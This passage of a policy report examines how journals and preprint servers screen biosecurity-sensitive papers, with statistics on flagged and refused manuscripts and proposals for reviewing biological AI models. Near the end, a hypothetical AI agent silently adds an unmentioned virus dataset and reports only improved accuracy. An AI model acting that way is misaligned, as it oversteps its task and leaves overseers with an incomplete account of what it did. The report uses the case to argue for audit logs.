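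Policies now seem to be more common, at least at prominent journals. Hurst and Bobier (2025, *Applied Biosafety*) selected leading journals using Google Scholar Metrics and the SCImago ranking, and found relevant policies at about half of the life science journals and 22% of the AI journals. The increase since 2011 is probably smaller than it looks, because Resnik's team sampled journals at random and leading journals are more likely to have policies of all kinds.

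The low figure for AI journals matters more for biological AI models, because a group could send a paper on such a model to either kind of journal, and most of the leading AI journals would have no policy for handling it.

A journal with a screening policy may also find nothing of concern. *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking papers for dual-use potential in 2009 and told authors about it in 2010. By mid-2012, its editors had not received any paper that they thought someone could readily use to harm the public. They were not surprised, since most such research is outside the journal's scope.

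### Manuscripts flagged

Two publishers' figures, both reported by Rappert, include the total number of manuscripts, so a rate can be calculated. The table compares them with two studies of earlier stages of research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), described in *One Study, Two Paths*.

| What people screened | Total | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts at ASM journals, some time after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 1 in 5,300 |
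| Biological manuscripts at Nature Publishing Group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Annual progress summaries sent to NIH, 2009 | 3,444 | About 100 | 1 in 34 |
| Research registered with NIH's biosafety committee, 2004 to 2008 | 734 | About 12 | 1 in 60 |

The rows count slightly different things. ASM's three manuscripts went through an additional biosecurity review, while Nature Publishing Group's 28 were those it identified as having dual-use potential. In the NIH studies, investigators looking specifically for dual-use research raised the flags on a first reading. When investigators examined the dozen or so flagged registrations in more detail, they concluded that none had data or products that anyone could readily use to harm the public.

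Neither *Science* nor PLOS, the publisher of *PLOS ONE*, appears to have released comparable counts. bioRxiv's 5% includes papers declined for any reason, so it doesn't show how many were declined because of misuse risk. Denmark's biosecurity center, which licenses projects that could produce technology with direct weapons potential, told Rappert in 2014 that it had identified no publications that were dual-use research of concern (DURC).

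All these figures are more than a decade old, and none covers biological AI models. They still suggest that editors at large publishers flagged very few papers, even after the 2003 statement alerted them to the problem.

### What zero refusals can establish

Nature Publishing Group did not refuse any of its 74,000 manuscripts because of misuse risk. As of February 2023, ASM had never refused a manuscript or removed details from one for this reason, according to Gordon and colleagues. None of the 127 editors-in-chief had refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone.

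Zero refusals do not prove that the refusal rate is zero, but they do limit how high it could plausibly be. Suppose each manuscript has the same small chance *p* of refusal. The chance of seeing no refusals among *n* manuscripts is then:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is so high that this chance falls below 5%, zero refusals would be surprising. The chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works well when *n* is more than about 30. For smaller numbers, the table's last three rows use the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

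| Group with no refusals | Number | Highest plausible refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biological manuscripts at Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |
| Manuscripts in the ASM sample | 16,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,300 |
| Editors-in-chief in the survey | 127 | 2.4% of editors |
| Manuscripts flagged at Nature Publishing Group | 28 | 10% |
| Manuscripts reviewed by the US biosecurity advisory board | 6 | 39% |
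| Manuscripts given extra review in the ASM sample | 3 | 63% |

The top two rows show that refusal was extremely rare among all submissions. The bottom three are much weaker evidence of what happens once somebody has noticed a risk. Even if Nature Publishing Group were willing to refuse one flagged paper in ten, it could have refused none of the 28 by chance. The three papers at ASM are almost no evidence of how its committee would treat another.

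The result for editors is also consistent with 2.4% of editors, or 24 in every 1,000, having refused a paper. This assumes that the 127 editors were typical and remembered correctly.

These limits describe editors' decisions, not the number of dangerous papers. An editor who never checked for misuse risk would also refuse no papers on those grounds, so the calculation would give the same result.

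### Two known refusals

At least one journal has rejected papers because of their risks. In a 2015 letter, *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, Nightingale recalls an editor telling an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had rejected two manuscripts. One modeled anthrax attacks. The other concerned the detection of smallpox, and its author would not change it enough to satisfy the editor and later published it elsewhere.

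Harris knew of no other refusals from the decade before 2016. One of the two refusals changed only where the paper appeared. Two cases are a tiny sample, but they support the earlier concern that a refusal by one journal may achieve little.

The survey of editors could easily have missed this journal. The survey question was also narrow, because an editor who had refused a paper partly for its risks and partly for weak science could truthfully answer that she had never refused one on biosecurity grounds alone.

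### Papers that editors changed

Changes are harder to count than refusals, because readers who see only the published article usually can't tell what an editor asked for. Accounts of how often editors remove details seem to conflict. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* (2013), knew of no case of redaction in the life sciences before that year's two botulinum toxin papers. But *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) says editors had persuaded authors to redact or modify details "on several occasions".

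Both may be right. Most of the changes may have been small modifications rather than removals, and editors had little reason to publicize them. The 2014 article describes only one example at length, the H5N1 bird flu papers, which were eventually published in full.

A count of removals would also leave out the most common request, which is for authors to say more about safety. The botulinum papers are hard to classify too, because their authors raised the concern themselves. Counting it as something the journal's screening caught would be misleading.

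### The 1918 influenza, H5N1 and horsepox papers

The best-known disputes ended in publication. The NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, reviewed only six manuscripts in its first decade or so, and journals eventually published all six. Harris included an NIH list of what the board asked for in each case.

| Papers | What the board advised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two on the 1918 influenza virus, 2005 | Publish, explain the benefits to public health, and add an editorial | Published in *Science* and *Nature*, with an editorial |
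| One on the genetic diversity of smallpox virus, 2005 | Publish, with more about safety, benefits and the reasons for publishing | Published in *Science* |
| One on an anthrax vaccine, 2011 | Correct scientific weaknesses and reduce the chance of sensational coverage | Published in *Vaccine* |
| Two on H5N1 bird flu, 2011 and 2012 | At first, remove key details; later, publish revised versions | Published in *Nature* and *Science* |

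The board had the least effect on the 1918 paper in *Science*. According to the National Academies, the journal left out the text the board had suggested, so the editorial seems to have been the main visible result of the review.

In the anthrax vaccine case, the board thought the findings as written might count as DURC. It also found serious problems with the methods and interpretation, and expected that correcting them would remove most of the concern. This supports reviewing a paper's science and risks together, because an exaggerated result can look more dangerous than a correct one.

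Review had a much larger effect on the H5N1 papers, even though the findings appeared in full. The journals agreed when the board first asked for details to be left out, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government write a plan for giving the missing information to responsible scientists who needed it. The authors then revised both manuscripts and added information about how easily the viruses spread.

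In March 2012, the board recommended publishing the revised paper by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin in full. It also supported publishing the data and methods from Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands, but not as written. The vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. A dissenting member complained in a leaked letter that the board had been more concerned with "how to get us out of this difficult situation" than with properly assessing risks and benefits.

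A count of refused or redacted papers would not include the dispute's effects on timing, other research and policy. *Nature* published its paper online on May 2, 2012, about half a year after the board had received it. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers agreed to pause their H5N1 experiments for 60 days and later extended the pause. In March 2012, the US government issued a new policy on dual-use research.

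In 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by researchers who had used synthetic DNA to make horsepox virus, a relative of the virus that causes smallpox. According to *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researchers wanted to show that someone might do the same with smallpox and to start a discussion about it. Critics replied that there were safer ways to warn policymakers, and that the paper could make it easier to recreate smallpox.

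Musunuri and colleagues list the horsepox paper among those that editors, journal committees or outside bodies decided in favor of publishing. They do not describe any changes that resulted from review, so its effect on the paper is unclear and may have been very small.

Rappert suggests that these papers were published partly because people who review dual-use research generally expect someone to prove the risk but take the benefits for granted. This could explain why editors rarely refuse the papers they flag, but not why they flag so few.

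### Is there simply little dangerous work?

Journals may flag so few papers because very few of those they receive are dangerous. The count by Godbold and colleagues supports this. They found 20,099 papers that mention "gain of function" and judged 145 (0.7%) of them presumptively dangerous.

Even that number is too high an estimate of how many dangerous experiments there are. Of the 145 papers, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. Another 47 reported experiments on drug resistance, most of which studied changes in naturally occurring microbes without transferring genes to other organisms. That leaves 39 other experimental papers, including the 15 that met the US criteria for dangerous research.

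This count covers only published papers, which is the main problem with using it to judge journals. It leaves out work that an editor refused or an author decided not to write up. It is also based on a phrase that most researchers doing the relevant work avoid. The true share of dangerous papers among submissions could therefore be higher or lower.

The growth of biodefense research also counts against this explanation. After 2001, the US government spent billions more dollars on the field, and Rappert points out that much of the money went to the kind of research most likely to raise concern. One would expect editors to notice more papers of concern as a result, but they continued to find almost none.

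### Do authors adjust their work beforehand?

Authors may remove the most dangerous material, or choose a safer project, before an editor sees their work. In 2007, the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed AAAS members interested in the life sciences about dual-use research. Nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their own research because they feared it might help bioterrorists. Some had decided against doing a study, while others had changed whom they worked with or how they communicated their results.

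Only 16% of the scientists completed the whole survey, and those worried about bioterrorism were probably more likely to do so. But even if none of the others had ever changed anything, about 2.7% of everyone asked would have done so. That is far higher than the share of manuscripts flagged at Nature Publishing Group.

The two figures are not directly comparable, since a scientist may write a hundred papers in a career and change only one of them. The survey also relies on scientists' own accounts of what they did and does not show whether the changes made their work safer. Some scientists may have dropped useful projects that posed little risk.

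Still, the known cases fit this explanation well. The botulinum papers, the toxic-molecule comment and the Microsoft study all withheld something before a journal asked. The example study would be counted the same way. If an ASM editor flagged it and published it unchanged, the journal would record no intervention, although the group had already withheld its model weights.

### Does screening miss dangerous papers?

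Editors and authors may also fail to recognize a risk. Harris reports that British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists on several continents between 2004 and 2008, and that very few of the scientists had considered whether someone could misuse their work. Minari and colleagues add that most journals themselves do not always look carefully for biosecurity problems.

Twelve of the 15 papers in Godbold and colleagues' study were about bacteria or viruses, none of which was on the federal list of dangerous agents. A search for the names on that list would probably have missed all 12. In *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), the three specialists who assessed 22 published virus studies agreed that nine met the criteria.

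Godbold and colleagues' results show that journals publish work that specialists later consider dangerous, even though editors report finding almost none. The journals did not necessarily make a mistake, because an editor may have recognized the risk and decided that the benefits were greater. Some of the research would also not have counted as DURC under the list-based rules in force when it was published. Godbold and colleagues do not report which of the papers a journal had flagged.

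The NIH studies also suggest that routine screening overlooks many papers that a specialist would at least want to read. Investigators who deliberately searched progress summaries flagged about 1 in 34, roughly 75 times the rate at Nature Publishing Group. (A language model flagged an even higher share of preprint abstracts, 232 of 1,000, but those papers had already passed a word filter.) Broader definitions and the kinds of projects that NIH funds must explain some of this difference, but the gap seems too wide for them to explain all of it.

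Most of those papers would probably turn out to be harmless, as the flagged registrations at NIH did. The most likely explanation for the low figures is therefore that dangerous papers are rare, some authors make theirs safer before submitting them, and editors miss some of the rest. The available data are too poor to show how much each factor contributes.

### What data would settle the question

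To help distinguish between the explanations, specialists could reread a random sample of submissions that editors had not flagged, and journals could confidentially ask authors whether they had left anything out because of misuse risk.

| If this is the main reason for the low rate | Specialists who reread unflagged papers would find | Authors would report |
|---|---|---|
| Little dangerous work exists | Almost nothing | Few omissions |
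| Authors adjust beforehand | Almost nothing | Many omissions |
| Screening misses dangerous papers | A noticeable number of real concerns | Few omissions |

The sample of reread papers would have to be large. If specialists reread 3,000 unflagged papers and found none dangerous, they could conclude by the rule of three that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged papers was dangerous. At two hours a paper, the rereading would take 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. Journals could reduce the work by sampling only papers on pathogens, toxins and biological AI models. Reading 300 of those would be enough to detect a problem that affected 1% of them.

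Asking authors has a weakness, because they cannot report having reduced a risk they did not recognize. Their answers would be more useful if specialists also compared some early drafts with the submitted versions.

Publishers could also test their screening directly by sending editors invented manuscripts that raise a clear misuse concern but contain no usable details. The editors would have to agree to this in advance, without knowing when a test would arrive. If they flagged only half of these manuscripts, a low number of flags on real submissions would be much less reassuring.

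The simplest improvement would be for journals and preprint servers to publish annual totals of the submissions they received, flagged, sent to outside experts, and refused because of misuse risk. They should count added safety information, removed details and restricted access separately, because these changes have very different effects. A small journal could pool its figures with others so that nobody could identify a particular paper.

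Editors at the 2008 meeting suggested an online database of how earlier dual-use cases had turned out, but no public version appears to exist. Journals could also use such a database to record whether a paper they had refused was later published elsewhere, as the smallpox paper was.

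## Can review at publication catch AI-driven work that earlier checks missed?

Most figures on how often journals intervene predate AI-driven work, meaning studies that produce a biological AI model or that AI systems largely carried out. Some of this work reaches an editor before anyone has considered how it could be misused. Whether review can still help at that stage depends on who submits papers, what the authors have already released and what reviewers can examine.

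### Why publication could be a useful last check

Journals see research that other checks never reach, including privately funded work and work from countries with few rules. Musunuri and colleagues compared national oversight in ten countries that had published thousands of journal articles on the COVID-19 virus by July 2021. Six of them, including China, Germany and India, scored zero on an index covering oversight of dual-use research and screening of DNA orders. Those six accounted for about 72,000 of the 161,000 journal articles counted, although some articles may appear under more than one country. A university in a country without rules may still review its own research, and some of these countries may have changed their rules since.

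Editors also see finished results, so they can judge how well a model works, which a funder can only estimate from a proposal. Musunuri and colleagues would prefer risks to be identified earlier, but note that many concerns become apparent only when researchers write up their findings.

Scientists need publications to get jobs and grants, and research attracts much more attention in a prestigious journal. Editors therefore have some leverage when asking authors to manage access to a model or test what it can do.

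A journal rule that authors know about can influence a project long before they submit a paper. Smith and Sandbrink suggest that journals could ask for evidence that researchers assessed the hazards when they planned the study. If a leading journal did this, a private company would have a reason to do an assessment that no law requires, and might then choose a safer design. This could be the greatest benefit of review at publication, though it would be very hard to measure because editors would never see the riskier design.

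### Objections to relying on journals

By the time an editor reads a paper, the researchers have done the work. This is a serious objection to review at publication for experiments on live viruses, because an accident may already have happened. The objection is weaker for computational studies, because although someone could steal a model from a university's server, the risk probably rises most when anyone can download it. If the model is still private, an editor can help prevent its release.

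Review at publication often comes too late, because authors can put their model weights online months before a journal makes a decision. Even if most developers keep their weights private, most of the tools that RAND rated as high concern, which matter most here, were fully open source. A journal could announce that it expects developers to withhold the weights of high-risk models until its review is over, but that would influence only those who already hoped to publish there.

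Companies do not have to publish their work. If a company keeps a model private, no editor will examine it, but the public won't get the weights either. A company can also release the weights with a blog post, which gives everyone access without any review. Many companies do want scientific recognition, as Google DeepMind's decision to publish AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* suggests, so journals have some influence over companies that value publication but none over other companies.

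Authors can also take a refused paper elsewhere. In his presentation to the US biosecurity advisory board, Sever questioned how effective journals are across the whole publishing system. He listed hydroxychloroquine and the ideas that COVID came from 5G networks or comets, apparently as examples of bad science that journals had published, then added dual-use research of concern with a question mark. As a founder of preprint servers, he has an interest in how journals compare with them, but his doubt is reasonable because a dangerous result can be harder to recognize than an absurd one.

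This objection is convincing when a journal refuses a paper, but less so when an editor negotiates changes. Once their paper is published, authors who agreed to remove a table or restrict access to a model have little reason to release the material. A refused paper would also get fewer readers in a less prominent journal, although someone looking for dangerous information could still find it.

Reviewers of biological AI models read a description of the model but rarely find out what it can do, which is the most serious objection to relying on review at publication for these models. Musunuri and colleagues consider it uncertain whether peer review can reliably identify and resolve dual-use risks, even when reviewers have guidance. A journal could largely answer the objection by getting private access to the model and paying a specialist to test it, including after training it further. No journal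 appears to do this routinely, and there is no agreed standard set of tests.

bioRxiv and medRxiv have recently made a clearer commitment to specialist review. In openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published in October, the servers' operator says that dedicated human experts screen potential dual-use research of concern, including computational work with possible biosecurity risks. Earlier public descriptions mentioned only staff, volunteers and occasional advisers. openRxiv does not say who the experts are, how a paper reaches them or whether they examine linked code and weights. If they read only the manuscript, they will have the same problem as journal reviewers.

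### More papers for the same reviewers

Even a good review procedure can fail if editors receive more papers than they can read carefully. Submissions have risen sharply in 2026, though less clearly in biology than in computer science.

Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv's submissions doubled in two years and now generate almost 9,000 support requests a month. Josh Dahl (2026), general manager of ScholarOne, says that the system, which many journals use to handle manuscripts, also recorded rapid growth. The table also includes ICLR and STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing.

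| Where authors submitted | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 20,569 in September 2024 | 40,363 in September 2026 | Up 96% in two years |
| Journals on ScholarOne, all fields | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Up 33% in a year |
| ICLR | 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 | Three times as many |
| STOC | About 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 | About twice as many |
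| bioRxiv and medRxiv | No figures given | No figures given | More AI-assisted papers, but no "deluge" |

These figures do not show how much of the growth is due to AI. Dahl points out that the pattern at ScholarOne would fit either a real expansion of research or a wave of low-effort papers. The increase at ICLR matters most for biological AI models, which often appear at such conferences.

Biomedical authors use AI to write. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Kobak (2026) estimated from changes in word frequencies that 89% of open-access papers showed signs of it by the end of 2025. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She used software that looks for AI-written passages and found at least one such passage in 12.4% of papers published in 13 journals in 2025. The two methods measure different things,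 since an author who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar may adopt its vocabulary without letting it write whole paragraphs.

Signs of AI writing don't show who designed the research, so they are almost useless for finding dangerous papers. A Chinese news report, 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"), quotes Andrew Gray of University College London, who says that detection tools cannot distinguish text written entirely by AI from text that AI only polished. A journal that looked more closely at every paper with signs of AI writing would have to examine most of its biomedical papers.

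Submissions rose 81% at ScholarOne journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl notes that the fastest-growing journals often rely on part-time editors and volunteers. These journals are probably also among the least likely to have a dual-use policy, and a group whose paper a larger journal has refused could easily take it to one of them.

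More papers also mean more false alarms. In the earlier example of a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless papers, about one flag in 12 was correct. If the server received another 10,000 harmless papers, the number of false flags would double to about 200, and only one flag in 23 would be correct. Specialists would have nearly twice as many flagged papers to read, but no more of them would be correctly flagged.

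An outbreak would add to the pressure. Musunuri and colleagues warn that journals may speed up reviews in an emergency and tolerate more risk, although dangerous information can outlast the emergency.

### Limits on authors

Publishers and servers have responded with new rules, mostly meant to keep out careless or trivial work. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three active at a time, according to the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026). It still received 42,000 new papers that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). If such a limit reduced submissions, it could give moderators more time for each paper, but it would not stop anyone from submitting a single dangerous one.

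arXiv also suspends authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). This catches people who did not read their own paper. A group that carefully checked a dangerous result would have no trouble with the rule.

Yam News (2026), citing MedPage Today, reports that the publisher Frontiers refused more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year because they were simple analyses of public data. Frontiers now requires papers based only on bioinformatics or public data to include new experimental validation or further data from the authors' own institution.

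Requiring experimental validation is a reasonable way to discourage trivial papers, but it could increase biosecurity risk. If a journal required an experiment from the group behind the example study, the group might ask a partner to make and test some of the altered viral proteins that its model had ranked. The partner could probably do this safely with harmless stand-ins for the virus, but the requirement would still have turned a computational project into a laboratory one and created new data on immune escape. Before asking for validation, an editor should consider whether the experiment would itself need a dual-use review.

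### What STOC tried

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference unrelated to biosecurity, has had to deal with AI-generated research sooner than most biology journals. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that studies done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for a major conference, are becoming more frequent. STOC's program committee was concerned that authors could now solve important problems without understanding them, and would be unable to answer questions about their own papers.

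For 2027, the STOC committee limited each author to five submissions and required authors to give their names. It also required a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work aloud, though authors may use AI to prepare the slides. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665. The limits may have prevented a larger increase, but they did not return the conference to its earlier size. Most authors probably would not have submitted more than five papers anyway.

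STOC requires authors to post every paper on arXiv before the submission deadline, partly so that reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality. This rule would be harmful in biology because every paper would be public before a reviewer could raise a concern. A biology journal would do better to give reviewers a private AI tool, which STOC is also exploring.

A more useful idea is for the journal to hold a confidential video call with the researchers whenever a paper raises a dual-use concern. An adviser could ask how they chose their data or why they think the model fails on other viruses, and would soon notice if none of them knew.

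### When AI agents design and run the study

An AI agent can plan a series of steps, such as finding data, training a model and testing it, and carry them out with software. Avasthi argues that research assisted by agents is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She adds that agents can run analyses overnight, so a researcher can move from one question to the next in days instead of months.

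The speed of AI agents weakens the earlier checks. A funder approves a plan that may cover three years of work, and an agent could go well beyond that plan in a week. Researchers are supposed to report important changes in risk, but they can only report the changes they notice. More risky work may therefore reach journals without an earlier review, just as editors have less time for each paper.

Most publishers and servers require that a person remain responsible for the work. STOC requires all authors to be human. arXiv's chairman says authors have "full responsibility" for work published in their name, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). openRxiv requires authors to be verifiable people affiliated with an organization it can contact about alleged fraud or misconduct.

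These rules establish whom a journal can hold responsible, but that person may not be able to answer the journal's questions. As Dahl notes, peer review assumes that authors can defend their claims and explain their methods. For a dual-use review, authors would also need to know what the agent tried but left out of the paper.

Suppose the group behind the example study tells an agent to make the model more accurate. The agent finds measurements for a related virus, adds them to the training data and reports only that accuracy has improved. The group then writes in its biosecurity statement that it has not tested the model on that virus. This is true, but the model may now work well on that virus without anyone in the group knowing. If an editor asks about other viruses, the group's answer will be honest but misleading.

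The agent's records could solve this problem. Software can log every dataset an agent opened and every model it trained, which is more than most scientists write down. A journal could ask authors of agent-run studies for a short summary of these records covering:

- the goal that people gave the agent, and who set it
- the data and tools it could use
- the models it trained, including any the paper does not mention
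- where copies of the files are, and who can open them

If the summary raised a concern, the editor could let an adviser read the full log in confidence. The log could be more sensitive than the paper, so the journal should not publish it as a supplementary file.

Conferences have begun to ask for similar evidence, though for a different reason. In its 2026 track for position papers, NeurIPS found it could not rely on authors' declarations about AI use, because so many submissions seemed to break the rules. It now asks authors to document how they produced a paper if AI seems to have played a large part. Biology journals have reason to be equally cautious. A study by She used software that classified six of 5,077 papers from 2025 as written entirely by AI, and none of the six disclosed any AI use.

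A person with no grant and no institution could also run AI agents at home. They could not post the paper on bioRxiv, because openRxiv requires an affiliation, but they could put it and the model on a personal website without any journal reviewing them.

### What each checkpoint can see

Publication review and the other checks see different parts of a project.

| Check | What it can see | What it cannot see | What it can still change |
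|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The plan, the people and the intended release | How well the model will work, and projects that other people pay for | The design, the training data and the release plan |
| Model release | The finished model, which a specialist can test | Models that stay private, and what users do with downloaded weights | Who gets the weights |
| Publication | Results from any country or funder, if the authors submit them | Unpublished work and, usually, what the model can do | The paper, and any files that are not yet public |
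| DNA synthesis | An order for physical DNA, whoever designed the sequence | Work that stays on a computer, and some dangers of unfamiliar sequences | Whether the customer receives the DNA |

The best time to test a biological AI model is just before release, when the model exists but nobody outside the developer has it. But the developer usually decides alone whether to release it. A journal could provide some outside review if the developer submitted its paper before releasing the weights.

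DNA companies can still act after every other check has failed. If someone downloads a model and uses it to design something harmful, the company that receives the order for the DNA may refuse it. The company can do this without knowing about the model or the paper, but it has to recognize that the order is dangerous, and Microsoft's researchers showed that AI-designed proteins could be harder to recognize.

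A journal could also ask to see the funder's risk assessment and compare it with the paper's results. If the model was much more capable than the funder expected, the editor would know the assessment was out of date.

### When late review would add protection

A late review helps only if several things go right. The authors have to submit the paper while the risky files are still private. Someone then has to notice the risk, and the authors have to accept a safeguard and keep to it. The share of missed cases that a journal catches is roughly:

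share caught = submitted × still private × noticed × safeguard kept

The figures in the table are invented. They show what might happen to 100 risky studies that earlier checks missed.

| Situation | Submitted | Still private | Noticed | Safeguard kept | Studies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 14 |
| Reviewers notice more | 70% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 25 |
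| More authors wait to release files | 70% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 25 |
| Both | 70% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 45 |

If half the authors had already released their files, even reviewers who noticed nearly everything would catch only a quarter of the studies. The real figures could be much worse, because developers who have never thought about misuse are probably more likely to post their weights early and less likely to mention a risk.

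More authors would wait if journals published a clear rule that applied before submission. The rule would have to cover only a small group of models, such as those that predict how a virus could escape immunity, to avoid delaying much harmless work. Preprint servers would need the same rule, since authors often post there first.

Reviewers would notice more if journals used their submission forms to ask about model weights, as suggested earlier for bioRxiv, and about whether an agent had done much of the work. Editors could then send a few papers to a specialist with time to test the model. This would also protect dual-use review from the growth in submissions, because the specialist's workload would depend on the number of risky models rather than the total number of papers.

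Authors would be more willing to accept safeguards if they did not lose credit for doing so. Smith and Sandbrink point out that some journals award badges for open data under rules that explicitly make an exception for personal data but not for security risks. A group that restricts its model for a good reason can therefore look less open than one that releases everything. Journals could extend the exception to security risks if a reviewer confirms that the withheld files exist and work as described.

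If a small company had built the example study's model with its own money, the journal's submission form might be the first place where anyone outside the company asked about misuse. That would be too late if the company had already put the weights online.
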